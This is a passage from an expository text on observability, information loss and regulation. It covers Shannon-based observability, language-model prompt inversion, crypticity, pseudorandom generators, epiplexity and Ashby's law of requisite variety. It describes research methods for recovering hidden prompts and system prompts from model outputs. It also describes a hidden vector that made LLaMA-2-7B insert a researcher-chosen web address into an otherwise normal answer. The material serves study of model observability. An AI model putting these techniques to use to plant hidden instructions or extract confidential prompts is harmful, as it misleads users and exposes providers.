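Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define observability with Shannon's measures, which also cover systems that are neither linear nor continuous. If $X$ is the state and $C$ is now what the sensor shows, the system is perfectly observable if and only if

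$$H(X \mid C) = 0,$$

so that the observer has no uncertainty left after reading the sensor. They call $H(X \mid C)$ the *sensor loss*. For one look at the lamp box, with all eight counts equally likely, the loss is 2 bits. If $C$ stands for the whole record up to the first change of the lamp on "run", the loss is zero.

Randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for losing information. The working lamp is not random and still loses 2 bits. A sensor that shows 1 or 2 at random for a cold block and 3 or 4 at random for a hot one loses no information about whether the block is hot or cold, because no reading fits both. For perfect control, Touchette and Lloyd require that every target state be reachable and that the starting state and control action together determine the result.

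This condition is stricter than Kalman's because it accounts for noise. If the gauge's errors follow a bell curve, any reading is consistent with a range of temperatures, so neither pair of blocks is perfectly observable, although both pass the rank test. The entropies also measure how much the two pairs differ in observability. An observer who knows little about the temperatures beforehand and takes two readings learns about 5.6 bits less about the first block when $b$ is 0.89 than when it is 0.5.

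### Language models with visible and hidden text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are observable. A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. They take the model's state to be its *context*, a window holding the last $c$ tokens. At each step the model computes activations from the window, selects a token, appends it and drops the oldest one. (The "feelings" in the title are partly a joke about a dictionary definition. They mean activations that run their course without showing in the text, and the paper makes no claim that models are sentient.)

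A user who sees all the text the model writes knows its state once it has written $c$ tokens, because the window then contains only tokens the user has read. If the user also saw the text the model started from, the user knows the state throughout. The proof uses no facts about language, so the result holds for any rule that picks the next token.

The result is also weaker than "observable" may suggest. The visible text uniquely determines the activations, but calculating them requires the weights, and the theorem does not help anyone interpret the activations.

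The argument fails if part of the context is hidden. Providers often put instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the user's text. Two system prompts can produce different activations but the same visible words. Liu and colleagues also prove that a model which feeds itself vectors instead of tokens can be unobservable. Their proof constructs a model whose visible output never changes, so it doesn't establish that trained models of this kind are unobservable.

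To find out how often different versions of a hidden element produce the same output, they ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, with many versions of that element. They always took the most likely next token and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The table gives the largest share of versions that produced identical text.

| What the user cannot see | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
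| One fixed token before the user's text | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector that matches no token | 70% | 15% |
| How many likely next tokens the model blends into a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

In a fourth setting, the memory held a running average of all earlier steps, and again the text did not identify the version. The test in the first row used 100 hidden tokens. An observer who considers all 100 equally likely starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the output that 35 of them share removes only 1.5 bits.

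These percentages are weak evidence about real system prompts, because a page of instructions usually changes the reply, while a single stray token in front of a sentence may not. Both models were also small and already dated in 2024.

The result also depends on the user's input. When Liu and colleagues optimised this input to expose differences between hidden tokens in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group shrank to about 1% of the 1,000 they tried. The optimised input was a vector that nobody could type, and they leave open whether a better one would separate every case.

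The researchers also built hidden vectors to produce specific outputs. With one of these vectors, LLaMA-2-7B's answer to a question about the dangers of language models began exactly as it would have without the vector, but then included an instruction to visit a seemingly harmless web address that the researchers had chosen. Finding such vectors took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. Each vector worked for a particular question, but they show that a run of harmless text doesn't rule out a harmful hidden prompt.

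### Later tests

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so those activations still identify the prompt. For any two prompts, the weights that would make the activations coincide form a set of zero volume. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training steps cannot move the model into it. Someone can still deliberately choose weights that make two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens the same internal code, and the proof does not cover models whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

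Like Kalman's rank test, "almost surely different" doesn't measure how large the difference is. Two blocks with randomly chosen cooling rates would almost surely pass the rank test, but so would two blocks with nearly equal rates of 0.9 and 0.89. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also measured the gaps in billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

They also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then does the same for each later token. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, although there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts. The algorithm works only with white-box access. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that for GPT-2, only one prompt matches the activations, and the difficulty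 is computing it efficiently.

So the prompt survives inside the model, and most of the loss comes when the model reduces a long list of probabilities to one chosen token. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured this on a model with 33 million known weights. They tried to recover random inputs of one to three tokens, using either the output text alone or the text plus some of the scores the model converts into probabilities. The table shows how often they recovered the exact input.

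| What the observer sees for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The highest score | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The ten highest scores | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

With text alone, the gains nearly stop after 50 tokens, as would be expected if several inputs lead to the same text. Some of the failures may instead come from the search. The slight fall in the last row must come from the search, since additional scores cannot remove information.

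In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts without using the language model's weights. They trained a second model to guess the prompt from the probabilities that the first model assigns to a few thousand tokens at each step. As in Kalman's test, they stacked outputs over time. Using one step, they recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. Using 64 steps raised this to 51%, because some words in a prompt affect the output only later in the reply. On a set of programming requests they reached 60%. System prompts were much harder to recover. On a 100-point measure of the tokens shared by the guess and the original, the method scored 89 for user prompts but 38 for one set of system prompts, or 51 after further training on 50 examples.

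### Systems with tools and memory

Current assistants search the web, run programs and keep notes between conversations, so their state includes more than the visible text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) counts retrieved documents, tool results and intermediate reasoning as part of it. The 2024 theorem would carry over only if the user could see all of this text, along with the system prompt and any saved notes, and could recalculate from it anything else that passes from one step to the next. A tool with its own state, such as a database that other people edit, would remain partly hidden even if the user saw every result.

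Mason and Anand go further and claim that nobody who sees only the final text can reliably tell a grounded answer from a plausible fabrication, even if the system looks things up. Their first theorem doesn't support that on its own. It concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question, so the model cannot both report a study when it exists and decline when it doesn't. They acknowledge that a model that looks up the study doesn't fit this description. A narrower claim does follow. If a looked-up answer and an invented one happen to be the same sentence, a reader cannot tell from the sentence which it is. Experiments would be needed to find out how often that happens.

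Skapars and colleagues argue that tools and retrieval do not change the basic recovery problem, because the model still turns input text into output text. But retrieved documents make the input longer, and their method fails on longer inputs. Given a 3-billion-weight model's full scores for the next token, their search recovered 94% of random three-token inputs and none of the ten-token ones.

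## How information becomes hidden inside a system

The model's scores very probably still identified the ten-token inputs that Skapars and colleagues failed to recover. Information can therefore exist in a system but be out of reach, while other information has been destroyed and no search can recover it. Systems hide information in four common ways. Different states can lead to the same next state, which erases the difference between them. A fact can depend on a combination of parts, none of which reveals anything about it alone. A system can store information that does not affect its later output. An output can also contain information in a form that takes too much computation to read.

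### States that merge

Pressing reset on the lamp box destroys 3 bits of information if all eight counts were equally likely, because nobody can then recover the previous count from the box, even by opening it. The lamp shows only part of the count, but the rest is hidden rather than destroyed, because the relays still hold it.

When a fixed rule $f$ turns a state $X$ into $f(X)$, the average loss is

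$$H(X \mid f(X)) = H(X) - H(f(X)).$$

Suppose a device holds one decimal digit. At each step it squares the digit and keeps only the last digit of the result:

| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| After two steps | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

With all ten starting digits equally likely, the entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 2.52 after one step and 1.72 after two. It falls no further, because the remaining digits, 0, 1, 5 and 6, each lead back to themselves. An observer can still determine whether the starting digit was even and whether it was a multiple of 5, but can no longer tell whether the device started at 3 or at 7.

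Later processing cannot repair such a loss. If a device computes $Y$ from $X$ alone, then for any earlier variable $W$,

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X).$$

Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*. It doesn't apply to an observer who wrote down the starting digit, because the note is a second copy outside the device. The loss affects only observers who arrive later and have only the device to examine.

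Someone with the system's table can detect merging by looking for a next state that appears twice under the same input, as state 3 does in Moore's machine. Without the table, an experimenter can put two copies of the system into different states, give both the same input, and check whether any later test can distinguish them.

### Information that exists only in combinations

Many staircases have one light and two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom, and flipping either switch changes the light. Write the switch positions as bits $X$ and $Y$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The light $Z$ is on when the positions differ, which logicians write as $Z = X \text{ xor } Y$. Someone who sees only the bottom switch learns nothing about the light, because it is on half the time whichever way that switch points. The top switch is no better. Someone who sees both knows whether the light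 is on:

$$I(X;Z) = 0, \qquad I(Y;Z) = 0, \qquad I(X,Y;Z) = 1.$$

*Synergy* is information that a combination carries and its parts do not. Here the whole bit is synergy.

Suppose ten switches, each set by a coin flip, control a light that is on when an odd number of them are up. The light shows the *parity* of ten bits. An observer who can see nine of the switches still has 0 bits of information about the light, because the tenth can reverse it. The same is true of every smaller group of switches. An engineer who looked for the cause by discarding each switch that didn't correlate with the light would discard all ten.

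Real bits are rarely perfectly fair, so a little information leaks out. With two switches, if the top one is up 60% of the time, the bottom one provides 0.03 bits about the light. The leak shrinks quickly as switches are added. With ten switches, if one is fair and the other nine are each up 60% of the time, the fair one provides about a fifth of a trillionth of a bit, too little to detect in a record of any practical length.

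An observer who can work the ten switches will notice at once that the light depends on them, because flipping any one switch while the others stay still changes the light every time. If the observer already knows that the light shows the parity of some of the switches, eleven tests are enough to find out which ones, one with all the switches down and one with each switch up by itself. Without that knowledge, the observer must test all 1,024 settings to rule out an exception.

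An observer who can only watch can also succeed if they suspect parity. Each record of the switches and light gives one equation, and about a dozen records usually settle which switches matter. If noise makes the record show the light wrongly one time in ten, ordinary equation-solving fails, and nobody knows a fast method for a thousand switches. Limited memory also makes parity harder to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner needs exponentially many random examples of a parity unless its memory grows at least as the square of the number of bits.

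Subtracting the information that parts provide separately from what they provide together can understate synergy, because any information the parts duplicate is subtracted twice. The subtraction correctly gives 1 bit for the staircase light. But suppose one gauge shows bits $A$ and $C$, another shows $B$ and $C$, and the observer wants to know both $A \text{ xor } B$ and $C$. Each gauge alone provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2, so the difference is 0, even though the observer needs both gauges to learn $A \text{ xor } B$. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Paul Williams and Randall Beer, 2010) proposed a way to count duplicated and combined information separately. Researchers have since suggested several other measures but have not agreed on one.

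Reading a neural network one activation at a time can also miss information, because the network can spread a feature over many activations. Researchers call this *superposition*.

### Stored information that leaves no later trace

A box with no inputs prints a symbol every second, partly at random. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) treats such a process as a channel that carries information from its past to its future by storing it in the present. The paper groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that may follow, and calls each group a *causal state*. A forecaster who knows the causal state can predict as well as one who knows the entire past.

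Three quantities follow from this. The *statistical complexity* $C$ is the entropy of the causal states, or how much a forecaster has to keep track of. The *excess entropy* $E$ is the mutual information between the past and the future, or how much the past helps with prediction. The *crypticity* is the difference, and it equals the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains for someone who sees the entire future:

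$$C = H(S), \qquad E = I(\text{past};\text{future}), \qquad C - E = H(S \mid \text{future}).$$

Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, work through a simple case called the *golden mean process*. It prints 0s and 1s under one restriction: a 0 never follows a 0. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely. (The number of permitted sequences grows by the golden ratio with each extra symbol, hence the name.)

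1. There are two causal states, "the last symbol was 1" and "the last symbol was 0". In the long run, two thirds of the symbols are 1s. The entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split is 0.918 bits, so $C = 0.918$.
2. A forecaster who knows nothing of the past has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. One who knows the last symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty after a 1 and none after a 0, which averages 0.667. The past is therefore worth 0.252 bits. Since only the last symbol matters, and it affects the later future only through the next symbol, $E = 0.252$.
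3. The crypticity is $0.918 - 0.252 = 0.667$ bits, after rounding.

Suppose an observer starts watching the process and tries to work out which state it was in when they started. If the first symbol is a 0, the state must have been "last symbol 1", because a 0 cannot follow a 0. If the first symbol is a 1, either state is equally likely, and the process behaves identically from then on, so no later symbol can reveal which state it was. The first symbol is a 1 two times in three, and each time 1 bit of uncertainty about the starting state remains, which gives the average of 0.667 bits.

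*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) describes this by tracing a path from every state the process might have started in. Some paths end because a state cannot produce the symbol that appeared, and the observer then learns something about the starting state. Other paths merge, which leaves fewer possible current states but makes the starting state permanently ambiguous. Crypticity measures the ambiguity that merging leaves. Moore's experimenter lost the ability to identify the starting state in the same way, even though he could choose the inputs.

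A process can therefore be cryptic even when its present state is observable. Anyone who knows the rules of the golden mean process and saw the last symbol knows its present state exactly. The state when the observer arrived is hidden, but only from someone who has the later symbols and not the earlier ones.

The *even process*, another example from the work of Mahoney and colleagues, prints 1s only in unbroken runs of even length. It has two causal states. In the first, the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and either symbol is equally likely to come next. In the second, the number is odd, and the next symbol must be a 1. $C$ is again 0.918 bits, but the crypticity is zero, because an observer can work out which state the process was in by counting the 1s before the next 0. However, the present state is harder to find than in the golden mean process. An observer who arrives in the middle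 of a run of 1s cannot know whether the number so far is odd or even until a 0 appears, and no fixed number of symbols is sure to include one.

A printer with 1,024 symbols is a more extreme case. Each second it repeats its last symbol with probability 1%, and otherwise prints one of the 1,024 at random. Each symbol leads to a slightly different forecast, so there are 1,024 causal states.

| Process | $C$ (bits) | $E$ (bits) | Crypticity (bits) |
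|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
| Lamp box, always on "run" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Printer with 1,024 symbols | 10 | 0.024 | 9.976 |

$E$, which measures how well a process's past predicts its future, is a lower limit on how much the process stores. The printer's $E$ of 0.024 bits therefore does not show that it stores little. Ellison and colleagues add that $E$ is the same whether a record is read forwards or backwards, while the statistical complexity of some processes depends on the direction, so $E$ cannot reflect all of a process's structure.

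The opposite inference, from $C$ to the hardware, is also unreliable. A forecaster needs the 10 bits, but a builder could design the printer to use fewer. The printer could make its 1% decision one second early and store the last symbol only if it was going to repeat it. Its output would have exactly the same statistics, but the entropy of its internal state would be only 0.18 bits. It needs less than the forecaster because its state includes the result of a chance event that has not yet affected the record. The builder could also have added any number of unconnected relays without changing the output. From the output alone, we can infer only that the printer stores at least 0.024 bits.

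To detect crypticity, an observer needs a record long enough to group pasts by what follows them, and must then compare $C$ with $E$. For the printer, this takes about a million symbols. In a record of that length, each symbol follows itself about eleven times, compared with the one time expected by chance.

### Information that is too costly to extract

A sender can hide a message bit $M$ by choosing a fair secret bit $K$ and sending $M \text{ xor } K$. As with the staircase light, the transmitted bit alone provides no information about $M$, so a faster computer would not help an eavesdropper who lacks the key. But this method needs a fresh key bit for every message bit. Most software instead uses a fixed calculation to stretch a short random *seed* into a long stream of key bits. Secrecy then depends on how hard the calculation is to reverse.

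A *pseudorandom generator* is a calculation that stretches a short random seed into a longer string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. It may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than one over any such power as the seed gets longer. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes all these tests exactly when no efficient method can predict the next bit of its output from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

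Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the whole stream is at most 128 bits. Once an observer has seen the first few hundred bits, almost certainly only one seed fits them, so the remaining entropy is practically zero. But the observer still has to find that seed, and if the only way is to try all $2^{128}$ possibilities, a computer that checked a billion a second would need about $10^{22}$ years.

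Shannon's formulas don't capture this because, as with the digits of π, they don't include the effort of calculation. Finzi and colleagues define a version of entropy for observers with limited computing time, and prove that a pseudorandom stream of $n$ bits has almost $n$ bits of this entropy, so these observers effectively can't distinguish it from coin tosses.

These generators depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Formally, "hard to reverse" means that any efficient method, given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces $f(x)$. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers assume they do because decades of attempts to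 reverse the best candidates have failed.

Finzi and colleagues tested neural networks on an *elementary cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They used Rule 30, one of 256 possible rules, which mathematicians believe is hard to run backwards. A network trained to predict the row eight steps after the starting row did as well as Shannon's entropy allows, but one trained to recover the starting row from the later row fell short of that limit.

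An observer cannot detect this kind of hiding from the output, because a good generator is by definition one whose output passes every practical test. A record that looks random could come from a coin inside the box or from a 128-bit seed. Opening the box will usually settle which, because anyone who finds the seed and the program can calculate the rest of the stream. But a one-way function can hide information even from someone who has opened the box. For example, a well-designed computer stores the result of applying a one-way function to its user's password, rather than the password itself, and checks each attempt by applying the same function. A thief who copies the entire memory gets that result and still has to guess the password. Black-box evaluation of trained models is limited for the same reason, since data can determine an answer that nobody can feasibly compute.

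### Machines that are hard to learn from examples

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that this difficulty extends to finite-state machines like those that Moore and Angluin studied. Their learner receives random input sequences, each with the machine's final output, 0 or 1. It has to predict the output for new sequences slightly better than a coin toss, and may use any kind of rule. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner of this kind for all finite-state machines could break standard cryptography, including RSA.

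In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random messages to make any number of examples, each pairing a ciphertext with one bit of its message. A machine that contained the private key would produce that bit from the ciphertext. If a learner could imitate the machine from examples, it could read the same bit in other people's messages, which is enough to break the system. Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite automaton of moderate size can do the decryption if each ciphertext is written in a longer form that includes intermediate results anyone can calculate.

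The difficulty is in finding a machine that fits the data, rather than in getting enough data. For a machine with 1,000 states and two inputs, a standard counting argument shows that about 145,000 random examples are enough. With 99% probability, any machine of that size that fits them all will be right on at least 90% of new cases. But no known method can efficiently find a machine that fits for every automaton.

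This is consistent with Angluin's result, because L* chooses its own inputs and receives counterexamples, while the learner of Kearns and Valiant has to take whatever examples arrive. For finite automata, being able to experiment can turn a problem as hard as breaking a cipher into an easy one. Kearns and Valiant's theorem shows that no efficient method works for all automata if the ciphers are secure, but it doesn't show how many of the machines engineers meet in practice are hard to learn. The ciphers are assumed to be secure only against ordinary computers, since a large quantum computer could break them.

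### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), adapted Shannon's mutual information to observers with limited abilities. One first specifies a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer can use. The observer's uncertainty about $Y$ is the average number of bits by which the best rule in the family falls short of certainty:

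$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\right].$$

The *usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much this falls when the observer gets to see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible rule, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Suppose an observer of the light with ten switches can only give each switch a weight, add up the weights and turn the total into a probability. The observer can do no better than ignore the switches and answer "50%" every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. It is 1 bit for an observer whose family includes the rule "check whether an odd number of switches are up".

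Processing can increase usable information, but under the data processing inequality it cannot increase information by Shannon's measure. If a helper adds an eleventh indicator showing the parity of the other ten, the first observer's usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. Decrypting a file also increases the information its reader can use. Usable information also depends on direction. An ordinary observer can calculate the product from the primes but can learn very little about the primes from the product, although in Shannon's terms each determines the other.

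Usable information depends on the chosen family of rules, and a different choice can change it from 0 bits to 1, so a figure means little unless the family is stated. Finzi and colleagues, who propose a competing measure, add that $\mathcal{V}$-information limits how long a rule may take to run but not how long it takes to find. For example, if a box encrypts everything with one fixed key, the family "all programs that finish within a second" includes a decryption program with that key built in. All the information then counts as usable, even if finding that program is infeasible. Restricting the family to rules that a given training method can reach from a given amount of data would avoid this problem but complicate the definition.

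### Epiplexity

The competing measure is *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Finzi and colleagues wanted to know how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data, as opposed to how much of the data remains unpredictable. For a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P$ that minimises the total

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The program has to run within the limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the *time-bounded entropy*. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can state that all sequences are equally likely, and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. A pseudorandom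 stream gets the same figures as the coin tosses.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's *loss* is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the network's predictions. A simple method adds up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss exceeds its final value. Suppose a network reads five blocks of a million tokens each, with losses of 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits per token. The final loss is 3, so the excesses are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the estimate is 3.7 million bits. The sum is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once.

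In one experiment, the networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex patterns | Medium | High |

All three programs are about equally short, so the differences come from how much a limited observer can learn from their output. In a variant with rule 30, the researchers hid some of the starting cells from the network. The computation the network needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if it was trying every way of filling them in.

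A further test with rule 54 showed that a more powerful observer may find less structure. With a small computing budget, the best network predicted the final row directly, learning increasingly elaborate regularities as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this network had learned the simple rule. A complicated description of a black box may therefore result more from the observer's limited computing power than from the box itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

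With the same computing budget, English web text had the highest epiplexity, chess games came next and small images came last. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves had higher epiplexity and time-bounded entropy than records that gave the moves first. After further training, networks trained on the position-first records solved chess puzzles about as well as those trained on the moves-first records, and were better at judging who was ahead.

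Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the excess loss does not give a rigorous estimate of epiplexity. The result is typically several times larger than that of a stricter method, though both usually rank data sets similarly. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long. Their theory also guarantees very little epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. Epiplexity also does not identify what an observer has learned, since two data sets can have the same amount of structure when only one contains anything relevant to a given task.

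There is little evidence linking epiplexity to performance on new tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues call the link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original work. They trained small language models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks. With only five points, one outlier could account for much of that correlation. They then used a proxy for epiplexity to choose training data. A model with 1.3 billion weights reached an average accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. For a model a tenth of that size, the advantage over the earlier method was 0.1 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

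In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) show that a formula other researchers proposed as a quick substitute for epiplexity can give identical scores to two internal representations of the same input, although a simple classifier works perfectly on one and no better than chance on the other. They also trained image networks with different objectives, two runs for each. An observer could remove 84% of the prediction error for one type of network's internal values and only 19% for another's, yet the less predictable network classified images more accurately in six of seven tests. These experiments were small, with low accuracies throughout, and the constructed counterexample concerns the substitute formula, not epiplexity as Finzi and colleagues defined it.

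## Checking that a controller has enough responses and enough information

A good regulator also hides information about the disturbances it counters. Ashby imagines exposing two water baths to similar disturbances for a day and then comparing their temperature records. The worse bath's record shows when it was exposed to heat or cold, while the better bath's is so nearly flat that nobody could work out from it what the disturbances had been. For the same reason, passengers with a good pilot cannot tell how gusty it is outside.

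Some regulation is passive, like a tortoise's shell. An active regulator is like a fencer without armour, who needs enough different parries and enough information about his opponent to choose the right one. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum for how many different responses a regulator needs, and related theorems set a minimum for how much information it needs.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

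Suppose someone leaves the lamp box's counter at an arbitrary count from 0 to 7. That count is the disturbance. A regulator who can see the count may then either hold the counter or run it for one tick, and wants the final count to vary as little as possible.

| Count at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "hold" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
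| After one tick of "run" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The regulator can hold the counter when the count is odd and run it when the count is even, so that it always ends at 1, 3, 5 or 7. No plan leaves fewer than four outcomes. Each response leads to a given final count from only one starting count, so with two responses, at most two of the eight starting counts can end at the same final count.

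The same counting works for any table. If no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, then

$$\text{outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}.$$

In logarithms, with $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ for the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, this becomes

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

For the counter, that is $3 - 1 = 2$ bits. The regulator could reduce the outcomes to two if it had four responses, such as running for zero to three ticks, and to one if it had eight. This is the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby shortens to "variety can destroy variety".

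Varieties can be subtracted only when they are measured as logarithms. Plain counts are divided instead, so eight disturbances and two responses give a minimum of $8/2 = 4$ outcomes, not $8 - 2 = 6$. Even the best regulator may not reach the minimum. One of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes. But the best choice of responses leaves five, because two of the disturbances lead only to outcomes that no other disturbance can produce.

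The law compares a regulator with the disturbances, not with the system, so it doesn't imply that a regulator must be as complex as the system it controls. Ashby calls the size of the system irrelevant in itself. Large systems are usually harder to regulate because their many parts let in more kinds of disturbance. A regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances only if only one outcome is acceptable. Two responses are enough for the counter if any odd count is acceptable.

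### Disturbances that a system absorbs unaided

The box's reset switch seems to break the law, since one response takes all eight counts to 0. But reset gives the same outcome for different disturbances, so the law's condition does not hold. Ashby gives a correction for such cases. If each response can give the same outcome for up to $k$ disturbances, then

$$V_O \ge V_D - \log_2 k - V_R.$$

For a regulator that can only press reset, $k$ is 8 and the minimum is $3 - 3 - 0 = 0$ bits. (The electronic edition of Ashby's book prints $\log V_R$ in this formula, which is a slip, because $V_R$ is already a logarithm.)

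A building is an intermediate case. Suppose there are 64 kinds of weather, and the walls are thick enough that, at any heater setting, each indoor temperature results from four kinds of weather. With four heater settings, at least $64/(4 \times 4) = 4$ indoor temperatures remain, or $6 - 2 - 2 = 2$ bits. Thicker walls and more heater settings can therefore substitute for each other.

### Responses need information

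With the lid closed, the regulator can see only the lamp, but it now has eight responses, running for zero to seven ticks. It can look once before choosing. One good plan is to run for four ticks if the lamp is dark and hold if it is lit, which always leaves the count at 4, 5, 6 or 7, again four outcomes. The six extra responses don't reduce the number of outcomes because one look at the lamp provides only 1 bit of information.

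Ashby covers this case with a second version of the law, which uses entropies. For a disturbance $D$, response $R$ and outcome $E$, the condition is now $H(E \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R)$, meaning that the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance when the response is known.

1. The entropy of $D$ and $R$ together can be written in two ways, so $H(D) + H(R \mid D) = H(R) + H(D \mid R)$.
2. By the condition, the right-hand side is at most $H(R) + H(E \mid R)$.
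3. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so this is at most $H(R) + H(E)$.

Rearranging gives

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - \big[H(R) - H(R \mid D)\big] = H(D) - I(D;R).$$

The bracketed term is the mutual information between the disturbance and the response, so responses reduce uncertainty about the outcome only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. A regulator that picks at random among a thousand responses does not reduce this uncertainty.

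A regulator that keeps observing the lamp can do better by running the counter until the lamp turns from dark to lit, when the count is always 4. Each of the eight starting counts takes a different number of ticks, from one to eight, so this regulator uses eight responses and gathers all 3 bits.

Ashby concludes that a regulator cannot remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel. He identifies this limit with Shannon's Theorem 10, which concerns a noisy line with a second line for corrections. In Shannon's example, the noisy line garbles 1 digit in 100, and an assistant who sees both ends tells the receiver which digits to change. The assistant's line must carry at least 81 bits a second to locate the errors. The noise corresponds to the disturbance and the assistant to the regulator.

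The narrowest part of the route from disturbance to response limits how much a controller can regulate. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours. Together they bring him 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of the ten million that complete regulation would need. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Adding signallers would therefore not give him complete regulation, because he couldn't issue enough orders even with perfect intelligence.

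The same calculation applies when someone wants to change the outcome and not just keep it constant. Suppose a person chooses targets for a system at 20 bits a second, and disturbances would otherwise add 2 bits a second of unwanted variation. For complete control, the regulator needs 20 bits a second about the person's choices and 2 about the disturbances, and it has to act on the system at 22 bits a second. Ashby treats regulation as a condition of control because the person's choices do not fully determine the outcome unless the regulator blocks the disturbances.

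### Why control by error alone cannot be perfect

When someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the thermostat responds only after the water begins to cool. Ashby calls such a regulator *error-controlled*, because its response depends on the outcome it is supposed to control.

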